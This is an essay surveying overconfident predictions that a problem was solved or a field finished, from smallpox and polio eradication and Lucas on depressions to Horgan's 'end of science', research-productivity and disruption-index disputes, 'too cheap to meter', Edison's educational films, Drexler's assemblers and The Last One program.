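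Despite these advantages, the organisers of the campaign in West and Central Africa didn't know how to eradicate smallpox when they began, as Foege (1998), who worked on it, admits in *Confronting emerging infections*. They had five years to end transmission in 20 countries, and started by trying to vaccinate everybody. After eighteen months they switched to searching for outbreaks, isolating the patients, and vaccinating the people around them. This worked because smallpox spread slowly and the vaccine could still protect someone in the first few days after exposure. The campaign reached zero cases on time and under budget.

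The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. To make sure no cases remained unnoticed, the World Health Organization required at least two years without a case in each formerly infected region while health workers kept searching, and it offered $1,000 for a report of a genuine case. The virus took about two weeks to pass from one person to the next, so over two years a surviving chain of infection would have had to pass through more than forty people in a row without anyone reporting a rash. An international commission certified the eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly accepted its finding in May 1980.

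The claim that smallpox has been eradicated has held. The last known victim, Janet Parker, died in 1978 after the virus apparently escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England (Partin, 2025). Smallpox no longer spreads naturally, but it could return because two laboratories still keep the virus. Ending routine vaccination also left people with less protection against mpox, a related animal virus that spread around the world in 2022.

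Hinman had considered smallpox a good candidate in 1965. He ruled out plague and yellow fever because wild rodents carry plague and monkeys carry yellow fever. He was also hopeful about malaria, yaws, measles and polio, and thought that existing methods could eradicate epidemic typhus, since people were believed to be its only host. But in 1975 researchers found the typhus bacterium in American flying squirrels. In 2019, *Volume 100 of the American Journal of Tropical Medicine and Hygiene*, published in the journal that had printed Hinman's address, reported that only one human infectious disease had yet been eradicated.

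### Polio

Polio also has no animal host, and good vaccines exist. In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it by 2000. The campaign missed that deadline but has eliminated two of the three types of wild poliovirus and nearly all cases of the third. In the early 1990s Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year and Afghanistan about 2,000, according to Outbreak News Today's *Afghanistan reports 4 more wild poliovirus* (2026).

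The last few cases of polio have been hard to eliminate. WHO's *Polio Global update 26Nov2025* (2025) records five wild cases in the two countries in 2021, but 99 in 2024. WHO EMRO's *WHO EMR Polio Bulletin Issue No.1434, Week 12* (2026) reports 52 in 2025. KabulNow's *Afghanistan Records 15 Polio Cases in 2026, Highest Number Globally, WHO Reports* (2026) gives 18 for 2026 as of August, 15 of them in Afghanistan.

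Polio is much harder to detect than smallpox. Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so 52 paralysed patients imply roughly 10,000 infections, and the virus may still be present where no paralysed patients are found. Health workers therefore also test sewage. They found wild poliovirus in 741 samples from Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, and in one from Germany that October.

The main polio vaccine can also cause outbreaks itself, because it contains live, weakened virus that a vaccinated child can pass on. This helps to spread immunity, but where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can circulate long enough to regain its ability to paralyse. WHO reported 67 paralytic cases from such vaccine-derived strains and 25 from wild virus in the six months to 25 November 2025. In 2016, after wild type 2 had disappeared, health officials removed type 2 from the oral vaccine to prevent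 it from causing more outbreaks. But some vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating, and it spread among children who now had no protection against it.

### Lucas and the prevention of depressions

Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, made the most famous claim of this kind in economics in his January 2003 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Macroeconomic Priorities*. Lucas said that economists had founded macroeconomics in the 1940s to prevent another Great Depression, and that the problem of preventing depressions "has been solved, for all practical purposes", and had been for decades.

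He was mainly arguing that governments could gain little by smoothing the economy further. He imagined a consumer whose spending follows a steady trend with random ups and downs, and asked what share of it, λ, the consumer would give up to be rid of them. The answer is approximately

λ = ½γσ²,

where σ measures the size of the fluctuations and γ how much the consumer dislikes risk. For American consumption from 1947 to 2001, σ was 0.032. With γ equal to 1, λ comes to 0.0005, or one-twentieth of 1 per cent. By comparison, he valued ending a 10 per cent inflation at 1 per cent of income.

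The years from 1947 to 2001 contain no depression, so Lucas's calculation measures the cost of ordinary recessions and can't show whether another depression might come. American consumption per head fell by about a fifth between 1929 and 1933. A one-in-a-hundred chance each year of a similar loss, lasting one year, would cost 0.2 per cent of consumption on average, four times Lucas's estimate, even for someone indifferent to risk.

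Lucas knew that his theories had gaps. In another 2003 paper, quoted in Econlib's *Lucas on Keynes* (2016), he said that the newer ones "don't let us think about" the American experience of the 1930s or financial crises. When the crisis arrived, Time asked whether he had changed his mind. He replied that he had not foreseen the shortage of ready money in the financial system and would have written the address differently if he had. But he suggested waiting to see whether a depression came, and thought there was a good chance of avoiding even a major recession.

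A major recession did come, and Vox's *The Great Recession was awful* calls Lucas's 2003 claim untrue. His defenders can answer that he was talking about depressions, and that the United States didn't have one. American output fell by about 4 per cent and unemployment reached 10 per cent, compared with about a quarter and roughly 25 per cent in the 1930s. Lucas had also noted in the 2003 address that good monetary policy would require the Federal Reserve to counter instability in private banks, which it did on a huge scale in 2008.

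This defence works for the United States, his benchmark, but not for Greece, which had no central bank of its own to rescue it. Greek output fell by about a quarter after 2007, and unemployment passed 27 per cent. The claim held only for countries whose authorities can and will mount an enormous rescue. In Hinman's terms, economists had learned to control depressions but had not eradicated them.

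### When the remedy changes the problem

Hinman's optimism about malaria rested largely on India, where spraying houses with the insecticide DDT had cut the number of people living in areas still under mass spraying from 450 million to 94 million. He knew that mosquitoes could become resistant to insecticides and malaria parasites to drugs, but he was still confident that malaria would eventually be eradicated. India's recorded cases then rose from about 100,000 in 1965 to more than six million in 1976. Resistance, insecticide shortages and lapses in surveillance all contributed to the rise.

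Resistance develops by natural selection. Wilson (1996), in *Infectious Diseases*, describes how the wide use of drugs and chemicals favours hardier microbes and insects. If one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, an infection of a billion bacteria contains about ten resistant bacteria before treatment starts. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply. *The Future of Infectious Disease* gives microbial populations of 10¹² to 10¹⁶ over a few days, so even very rare mutations turn up often.

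Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once because a microbe is much less likely to resist them all. If a second drug works in a different way from the first and also fails against one bacterium in 100 million, only about one in 10¹⁶ will survive both. David Kennedy and Andrew Read argued in 2017 that vaccines have a similar advantage, because they prepare the body to attack many parts of a microbe, and to do so before it has multiplied and produced many mutants. The smallpox virus never evolved a way round its vaccine.

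Bankers and investors can read the rules and adapt to them without waiting for a chance mutation. Lucas himself had made the general point in 1976. *Lucas and Sargent on Optimization and Equilibrium in Macroeconomics* explains his argument that the patterns economists find in past data depend on what people expect of current policy, and may disappear when the policy changes. The Mercatus Center's *The Legacy of Trailblazing Economist Robert Lucas* illustrates this with Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold. It would be foolish to conclude that Fort Knox needs no guards just because nobody has ever robbed it.

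Something similar happened with bank runs. In 1933 Congress created insurance for bank deposits, and ordinary savers largely stopped rushing to withdraw their money. Over the following decades, much lending moved to investment banks and money-market funds, which had no such insurance and fewer restrictions. By late 2007 the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for every dollar of its own capital, so a fall of little more than 3 per cent in the value of those assets could wipe out that capital. The run of 2008 came mainly from professional lenders, who refused to renew short-term loans. Economists disagree about how much of the risk-taking came from expecting a rescue and how much from misjudging house prices. Regulators afterwards made banks hold more capital, which is partly why companies now borrow heavily from private credit funds that aren't subject to those requirements.

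## Claims that discovery and invention are running down

A field can stop producing discoveries long before it is complete if the next discovery costs more than anyone will pay or is beyond the reach of any experiment. Horgan made this kind of claim about pure science in 1996. Economists and sociologists have since tried to measure whether research is slowing down, and they disagree.

### Horgan's argument and Rescher's rule

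Horgan (1996), in *The end of science*, an essay adapted from his book of the same name, argued roughly as follows:

1. Each great discovery can happen only once. Nobody can discover the periodic table or the structure of DNA again.
2. The picture of the world that scientists have drawn from these discoveries is true in outline, so their successors will extend it without overturning it.
3. The deep questions that remain, such as how the universe began and whether life was bound to arise, are probably too hard for anyone to answer definitively.
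4. Applied science will continue, but it tends to confirm existing theories, as lasers and transistors confirm quantum mechanics.
5. So pure science will have no more revolutions, only smaller and smaller additions.

He expected the most ambitious scientists to turn to what he called ironic science, meaning speculation that no experiment can check.

The first premise, that each discovery can be made only once, is true, but we can't infer from it how many great discoveries remain. The third premise has the same weakness as Stent's forecast for biology, because it covers only the questions that people were already asking. In 1998 two teams of astronomers tried to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe, and found that the expansion was speeding up. In *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?*, Horgan concedes that this discovery comes closest to contradicting him.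 He can still call it an addition, since Einstein's equations already allowed for it.

In the same article, the biologist Thomas Eisner objects that Horgan was wrong to equate science with the search for universal truths. Biologists also discover things that are true of only a few species, such as the dance of honeybees, and Eisner expected such discoveries to keep biology going for generations. Horgan largely agrees that many of them remain to be made, so the two men differ mainly over what would count as the end of science.

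Horgan has since become more pessimistic. He took nothing back when the book was reissued in 2015, and he won his bet against Michio Kaku about a unified theory. A physicist reviewing the book in Backreaction's *Book review* (2018) joked that people dislike Horgan because he made a bad prediction and turned out to be right, though she believes there is more to discover in her own field. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* (2026), Horgan wrote that his book "wasn't gloomy enough". He now thinks applied science is slowing down too, and he doubts that AI will change this.

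Nicholas Rescher, whom Horgan interviewed for the book, expected science to slow down but not to stop, and he gave a more exact account of why. Experimental History's *Science will only end once we've licked all the objects* quotes his explanation. Scientists learn about nature by interacting with it, so they have to keep pushing into regions of higher density, lower temperature or higher energy, which requires increasingly elaborate and expensive apparatus. In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Rescher proposed the rule that the number of first-rate findings grows only as the logarithm of the total effort. If ten units of effort have produced one such finding, scientists need a hundred in total for the second and a thousand for the third.

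### The rising cost of steady progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested whether equal advances require more research than they used to. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. Because laboratories also buy equipment, the economists divided total research spending by the average income of American men with a degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

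The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers kept up that pace from 1971 to 2014, but by 2014 it took 18 times as much research effort, so each unit of effort produced an eighteenth as much percentage growth. The 18-fold estimate depends on which companies' spending is counted, and industry-wide measures range from 8 to 26 times.

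Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation for other kinds of progress. Where the table gives a range, they counted the research in two ways.

| What researchers were improving | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% to −6.2% | 7 to 11 |
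| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| Supply of new drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |
| Survival of heart disease | 1968–2011 | −7.2% to −3.7% | 10 to 19 |

If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. That is an increase of about 5.5 per cent a year, or roughly 200-fold in a century. A country with a fixed workforce that started with one worker in a hundred doing research would run out of workers to recruit after about 86 years, so hiring alone can't sustain steady growth indefinitely.

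These results depend on treating a constant percentage as the normal rate of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls this an odd choice, because each doubling of chip density is a much larger step than the one before. At one doubling every two years, density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. If progress is measured by transistors added to a chip instead of percentage increase, each unit of research effort achieved more than 150,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. Bloom and colleagues admit that in some ways a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

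A second objection is that growth depends on more than research. Asterisk's *Ideas aren't getting harder to find* gives the example of plant breeders who keep producing better seeds that farmers don't buy. Crop yields would stagnate, and an economist looking only at yields would wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, counted patents using 45 years of data on all American firms that patent. The average number of patents per unit of research spending rose. Firms that increased their patenting continued to become more productive, by about as much as before, but the growth that patents didn't account for declined. Asterisk, describing an earlier version of the study, reports that firms produced three times as many "breakthrough" patents per dollar as in 1977, meaning patents whose wording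 differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, however, because American courts made them easier to obtain and defend from the 1980s, and companies began to file many of them as protection against lawsuits. Weak markets also can't easily explain the chip figures, since buyers eagerly bought denser chips. Fort and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the slowdown in the wider economy comes from a shortage of ideas, but Moore's law did become much more expensive to maintain.

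### The dispute over disruptive papers

Horgan's main new evidence in 2026 was Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million American patents with a measure called the CD index. It assumes that if a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the work it built on. For papers published in the following five years, the formula is

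CD = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number that cite only the paper itself, *B* the number that cite both the paper and something in its reference list, and *R* the number that cite only works in its reference list. If these numbers are six, two and two, the index is 4/10, or 0.4.

The index runs from −1 to 1, and an important paper can score low. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used existing theorems to calculate how electrons behave, scores −0.22, though it helped earn Kohn a Nobel Prize.

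Between 1945 and 2010 the average score fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences, and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. But the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed almost constant, and the average fell because scientists were publishing far more papers of other kinds. Even at face value, these figures give Horgan less support than he thinks, since his thesis requires great discoveries to become rarer, not just to make up a smaller share of a growing literature.

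In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) blamed the fall on faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Park's data included about 970,000 papers with this score, but a bug in the plotting software had left them off a chart where they would have stood out. The researchers looked up 100 papers that had the maximum score and no listed references in a similar, freely available database, and found that 93 of them cited earlier work. Such gaps became less common as databases improved, so average scores would have fallen even if science hadn't changed. When the researchers removed the maximum scores, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

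Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' own database contained many items that aren't research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides and 26 children's books by Dr. Seuss. The critics had looked up 100 papers. Park and colleagues' main database included 48 of these and listed the references correctly for 45. They also applied the critics' statistical model to their own data and still found a fall in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, which they compared to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

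Nature published the criticism and a reply on 12 August 2026. In Vrije Universiteit Brussel's announcement, the critics' leader, Vincent Ginis, says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, though this doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that the decline remains and is large. Both descriptions have some basis, since a fall of 0.082 is too big to be chance but is less than a quarter of the original fall in the physical sciences. Some of that difference comes from the model's other adjustments, such as one for the number of references per paper. The critics' title also became milder in the published version, where the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

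Other researchers doubt that the index measures disruption at all. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores should fall simply because there is more and more work to cite. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, in The Economist, reports that their reanalysis suggested disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015.

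In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) compared countries using data from another study based on the index. Iraq and Nigeria came first, with positive scores for 57.5 and 56 per cent of their papers, against 26.9 per cent for China. This may be because researchers in smaller scientific systems cite local work instead of internationally known papers. The comparison shows that citing habits can change the score a great deal without any revolution in ideas, though a trend within one country could still be meaningful.

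Park and his co-authors also helped compile a list of 105 studies of the question. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the large majority found a decline, including several that used no citations, such as a comparison of car models and another of Japanese woodblock prints. The exceptions include fetal surgery and AI research after 2014, both young or fast-changing fields. The number of studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because many apply the same index to overlapping databases and would share any fault in the index. The studies of products avoid that problem, but they may not show that invention in general is running down. In one study of mobile phones, for example, each company's first product lines were the most disruptive, as one would expect in any new industry.

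### Patent officials and the end of invention

People mocking such claims often quote Charles Duell, the US Commissioner of Patents from 1898 to 1901, as saying that everything that can be invented has been invented. No one has found the remark in anything he wrote or said. In his report for 1899, he described the rapid growth in patents and asked Congress to improve the patent system. The British humour magazine Punch printed a nearly identical sentence as a joke that year.

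The related story about an official who resigned because nothing was left to invent was circulating before the Duell quotation became famous. Eber Jeffery investigated the story for the Journal of the Patent Office Society in 1940 and found no evidence for it. He thought it probably came from the 1843 report of an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who wrote that the yearly advance of the arts "taxes our credulity" and seemed to presage the time "when human improvement must end".

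Jeffery read Ellsworth's sentence as a rhetorical flourish about how fast invention was moving. The rest of the report supports that reading, because Ellsworth went on to discuss improvements he expected. When he resigned in 1845, he gave private business as the reason. Duell never made the claim attributed to him, and Ellsworth's sentence was hardly a forecast. The United States granted about 500 patents in 1843, more than 23,000 in 1899 and over 300,000 a year in the early 2020s.

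In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique. Electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed nearly every part of daily life, and a society can make those changes only once. A tap saved hours each day for a woman who had carried water from a well, but a better tap could save her only seconds. Gordon thinks computers and the internet mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information. American productivity grew quickly again from 1996 to 2004, but he considers that temporary.

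*Draft for comment*, an essay about whether slower progress is natural, quotes Gordon's phrase "the death of innovation, the end of growth". His forecast was less dramatic than the phrase. He expected American output per person to grow by 0.8 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040. He attributed this to an ageing population and weaker gains in education, as well as less powerful inventions. Growth was nearly 2 per cent a year up to 2024, more than twice his figure, though the forecast runs to 2040.

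Gordon's historical argument is stronger than his forecast. Indoor plumbing was a one-time change, but like Horgan's first premise, this is a point about inventions that people have already made. Someone in 1870 could have said the same about the printing press and the steam engine.

### Limits in people and the effect of new tools

The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who writes Experimental History, agrees with Horgan that much of today's science is in poor shape, but he blames scientists and their institutions rather than a shortage of things left to discover. He points out that people could have shown a thousand years before they did that heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones, or that maggots don't arise spontaneously from rotting meat. Medical researchers began using randomised controlled trials only in the 1940s, although such trials need no advanced equipment. He thinks science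 is held back mainly because nobody thinks to ask certain questions and because funders and reviewers consider some studies too strange.

Mastroianni's examples show that easy discoveries can go unmade for centuries, so a slowdown doesn't prove that only hard ones are left. But they don't answer Rescher's argument in fields where experiments need extreme conditions, such as higher-energy collisions, which imagination alone can't produce. Academic peer review also can't explain the rising cost of denser chips, since competing companies did much of that research and had good reason to avoid waste. Mastroianni says he will have lost the argument if people try many new ways of organising science and the measures of progress still sink towards zero.

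New tools can also make discoveries cheaper. Reading one human genome cost nearly $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, because engineers invented machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. Biologists could then study questions that had been too expensive. Bloom and colleagues also found that, on two of their measures for cancer, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. They suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find at first.

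Even with the gains from new tools and new industries included, research productivity across the American economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. To reverse the trend, AI will have to raise research productivity more than computers and gene sequencing did.

### Why rising cost does not imply an end

If research effort stopped increasing today, with the economy's productivity growing by 1.5 per cent a year, future growth would depend on why research gets harder. If research productivity halved every 13 years regardless of what researchers found, growth would also halve every 13 years. The economy's productivity would then level off only about a third above where it is now.

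But Bloom and colleagues suggest a model in which research gets harder because of what people have already found. Difficulty then increases only as fast as researchers advance. In this model the growth rate is proportional to *S*/*A*^β, where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of productivity reached so far, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. For the American economy they estimate that β is 3.4. If *S* stays constant and growth starts at a rate *g*, the level after *t* years is

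*A*(*t*) = *A*(0) × (1 + β*gt*)^(1/β).

With *g* at 1.5 per cent, productivity would be about 70 per cent higher after a century and 3.2 times as high after a thousand years. Growth would slow severely, but productivity would never reach a ceiling. If research effort instead kept growing fast enough to hold growth at 1.5 per cent, productivity would be about 4.5 times as high after a century.

The model assumes there is always more to find, which isn't true of every subject. Explorers ran out of continents because the earth is finite, and the cost of ships had little to do with it. Rising costs are not evidence of such a limit, because the next discovery can cost far more than the last whether ten remain or infinitely many.

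Cost can still end a line of research if the next step can't be split into cheaper ones. Physicists at CERN have proposed a new collider in a tunnel 91 kilometres long, and they estimate its first stage would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Paying for a tenth of the collider would not give governments a tenth of the discoveries. If they don't fund it, physicists may never find particles that only such a machine could produce, even if those particles exist.

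## Claims that one invention would replace all others

Invention could also end if one machine did the work of all the others. People who promised something like this usually meant a power source that would displace all others, a medium that would do the same, a machine that could make anything, or a weapon or communication line that would end war. Most of these promises failed, but some were narrower than the versions people repeat, and the digital computer did replace many other devices.

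### Electricity too cheap to meter

In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), the chemist Frederick Soddy thought people could transform deserts and thaw the poles if they learned to release the energy in atoms at will. He knew of no way to release it, so he was describing what would be possible rather than forecasting it.

Engineers had working reactors by 1954. That year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that it was "not too much to expect" that their children would have electricity at home "too cheap to meter".

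Strauss's defenders often say he meant fusion, which joins light atoms, not fission, which splits heavy ones and runs today's nuclear power stations. His agency's fusion programme was still secret, so he couldn't have named it. But *Too Cheap to Meter*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the phrase, reports that nothing in his papers supports their claim. A few days after the speech, radio interviewers asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He replied that he expected his children and grandchildren to have power too cheap to be metered, as water already was, and that the day might be "close at hand". When he disclosed the fusion programme in 1955, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

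He said he was speaking as a private person, because a government body should not make predictions. In 1956, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power*, he called it foolish to build atomic power stations all-out just to keep ahead of the Soviet Union.

Power companies disliked the phrase, and the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. This is still true of uranium fuel, which costs American power companies about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, while households pay about 17 cents. Most of the difference pays for building and running the power stations and the wires. If all of a household's electricity were nuclear, free uranium would cut the bill by about 3 per cent.

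A power company could still charge a flat monthly fee, as many cities did for water in the 1950s. But customers without meters have little reason to save electricity, so the company has to build more power stations to meet demand. New York City began putting water meters in most homes in 1988, partly to reduce waste.

In a 1954 speech, Lewis Strauss predicted that his listeners' children would have electricity too cheap to meter, but household electricity is still almost always metered. William Laurence, a New York Times reporter who heard the speech, predicted that within ten years nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete. He was roughly right about the fuel, which came to cost less than coal per unit of electricity, but reactors cost far more to build than coal-fired stations. Nuclear stations now produce about 9 per cent of the world's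 electricity, and about two-thirds of France's, while emitting very little carbon dioxide.

### Films in place of schoolbooks

Thomas Edison, whose company made films and projectors, told an interviewer in 1913 that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would be "completely changed inside of ten years". The quotation is genuine, unlike the remark about physics attributed to Kelvin, and appears in a newspaper printing of the interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*.

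Edison made the claim many times, and Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces the versions to their sources. In 1911 he said only that films would "largely supplement" printing. In November 1912 he said he intended to do away with schoolbooks, then corrected himself to say he would try. In 1922 he expected films to replace textbooks "largely, if not entirely" within a few years. In 1925, twelve years after the 1913 interview, he admitted that entertainment had won so far, but predicted that in ten years textbooks, as the main means of teaching, would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage. The Educational Screen, a magazine about films for teaching, called his original claim a "pompous absurdity".

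NYU's *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* attributes Edison's enthusiasm partly to his large financial stake in films. He planned to cover about 4,000 subjects and rent the films to schools for eight dollars a week. He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at two per cent and thought films could reach a hundred, but he offered no measurements. Pupils can take a book home, reread a difficult paragraph or skip an easy one, while a class watching a film has to go at the speed of the projector.

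Edison also thought films would end live theatre. The Evening Post's *Edison Thinks the Stage Is Doomed* (1913) quotes his forecast that actors would have to leave the stage to earn any money, and would work all year in big studios, perhaps in New York. Films did ruin most of America's touring companies, and big studios employed many actors, though mostly in Los Angeles. But theatres in New York and London still sell millions of tickets a year.

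Neither of the replacements Edison predicted happened. Teachers now use video constantly, but alongside books. Forecasters later had high hopes for other classroom machines, and Gizmodo's *Movies Will Replace Textbooks (1922)* mentions a 1945 prediction that radios would be as common in classrooms as blackboards.

### Drexler's assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a machine far smaller than a living cell that would build objects a few atoms at a time. Chemists usually mix substances and rely on random collisions between molecules, but Drexler's "assembler" would hold a reactive molecule against the right spot until it bonded. He wrote that assemblers would let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", including more assemblers. He expected the results to sweep the world within ten to fifty years, between 1996 and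 2036.

People often call this machine a universal assembler, but Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, point out that the term appears in Drexler's book only in a section heading. Drexler writes in his notes that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist". For example, a structure might resemble a stone arch that collapses unless every piece is already in place, with no room for scaffolding.

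Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in 2001 that molecular assemblers were impossible. He said that to control a reaction, a machine would have to hold each of the atoms involved. Its "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler.

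Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. It would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours, and enzymes already do precise chemistry without holding every atom separately. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that no living thing can make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler said his factories would use no enzymes or liquid and would bring molecules together mechanically. Smalley compared this to trying to make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Many atoms have to move in a coordinated way during a reaction, and he thought the list of reactions a mechanical arm could reliably produce would be "very, very short".

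Researchers at a company called CBN Nano Technologies have recently carried out a few such reactions. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) describes how they add carbon to a silicon chip:

1. They scatter tall molecules thinly over a silicon surface. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms at the top.
2. They hold the chip, which has a flat tip, just above the surface at 4 degrees above absolute zero. A small current through the molecules lets them map the atoms on the tip.
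3. They switch off the voltage and repeatedly move a chosen spot on the tip towards a molecule and back, a little closer each time, until the carbon pair bonds to the chip.

The transfer worked in 184 of 197 attempts. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) reports that researchers can also remove silicon atoms at chosen positions. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* notes that Freitas and Merkle, who spent more than two decades on the theory, co-authored the main papers.

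Drexler was right that a machine can make chosen bonds without fingers or water. Smalley's doubts about how many reactions would work reliably are still reasonable. At a rate of 184 successes in 197 attempts, the chance that a hundred steps in a row would all succeed is about one in a thousand. Drexler calculated that a robot arm he designed on paper, with about four million atoms, might make one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

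Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide effective tools against poverty and disease, which it has not done. Drexler's deadline is still ten years away, and he was right about what he considered the first step, designing proteins from scratch. Biochemists couldn't do that reliably in 1986. In 2003, David Baker's laboratory created a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for such work. In the preface to a later edition, Drexler complained that molecular manufacturing had become "a taboo subject for a decade" in the United States. If so, progress has been slow partly because people made little effort, and the slow progress is weaker evidence that assemblers are impossible.

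### The last computer program

In 1981 a small British company released The Last One, a program so named because it was supposed to write all the programs anyone would need afterwards. In a report for Personal Computer World, also titled *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) suggested that the program "could become the last one ever written by a human being".

The user described the files that a new program would handle and built a design by picking steps from menus, such as reading a record or doing a calculation. The Last One asked for missing details and then wrote the program in BASIC. A program of 100 to 200 lines took five or six minutes. In *Development of The Last One* (1981), Tebbutt added that if the user changed a file's layout, The Last One rewrote every program that used that file.

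Tebbutt found the programs "absolutely bug free", by which he meant that they did what the design specified. If one didn't work properly, the fault had to be in the design, which a person still had to produce. EDP Analyzer (1983) describes office workers who had built several small systems without programmers and then tried a larger one to analyse accounts. The coding was easy, but they had not foreseen that the system would need data security, or that internal auditors would have to examine it because it might one day send bills to customers.

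James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982) makes a weaker claim than its title. The preface, which Willison (2025) quotes, says that computers were multiplying so much faster than programmers that most computers would have to work "at least in part without programmers". This prediction held up, since billions of people now use phones and spreadsheets with no programmer at hand, though programmers wrote the software. Visser's *a tiny history of software engineering* traces the hope of doing without programmers back to 1959 and the language COBOL. COBOL's designers made it resemble English so that non-programmers could read programs and perhaps write them, but it became very popular with programmers.

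Making programs easier to write also made more of them worth writing. *Enumerating full-time programmers* estimated that the United States had 180,000 full-time programmers in 1973, and questioned whether so many training courses were justified. The country now has about 1.7 million software developers. Tebbutt had foreseen this growth, expecting The Last One and similar products to expand the market and create more computing jobs than they destroyed.

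The programmer Jason Gorman, in a passage that Willison (2025) also reproduced, argues that the hard part of programming has always been "knowing exactly what to ask for", and that this will probably stay true for many years. That difficulty explains what went wrong with the menus of 1981. His argument is less certain to hold for AI models, which can discuss a vague request with the user and point out requirements the user has forgotten.

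### Weapons and wires that would end war

Richard Gatling, who patented his rapid-firing gun in 1862, explained his motives in a letter of 1877. He had seen how many soldiers died of disease during the American Civil War. He reasoned that if a gun let one man do the work of a hundred, it would largely "supersede the necessity of large armies", and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. He promised only smaller armies, not peace, but even this prediction failed because governments gave the better weapons to as many men as they could raise. They mobilised about 65 million in the First World War.

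The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled in her memoirs that her friend Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, told her in 1892 that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. He said that all civilised nations would recoil in horror and disband their troops on the day that two armies could destroy each other in a second. She published the memoirs seventeen years after the conversation, but other evidence of Nobel's views agrees with her account.

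Dynamite was never as destructive as the weapon Nobel described, and it was more useful to engineers, who blasted the Gotthard railway tunnel through the Alps with it, than to generals. Nuclear weapons came much closer to his description. Fear of them is probably one reason the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, so he may have been right about the horror such a weapon would cause. But he was wrong that countries would then disband their armies, since every country with nuclear weapons has kept its own.

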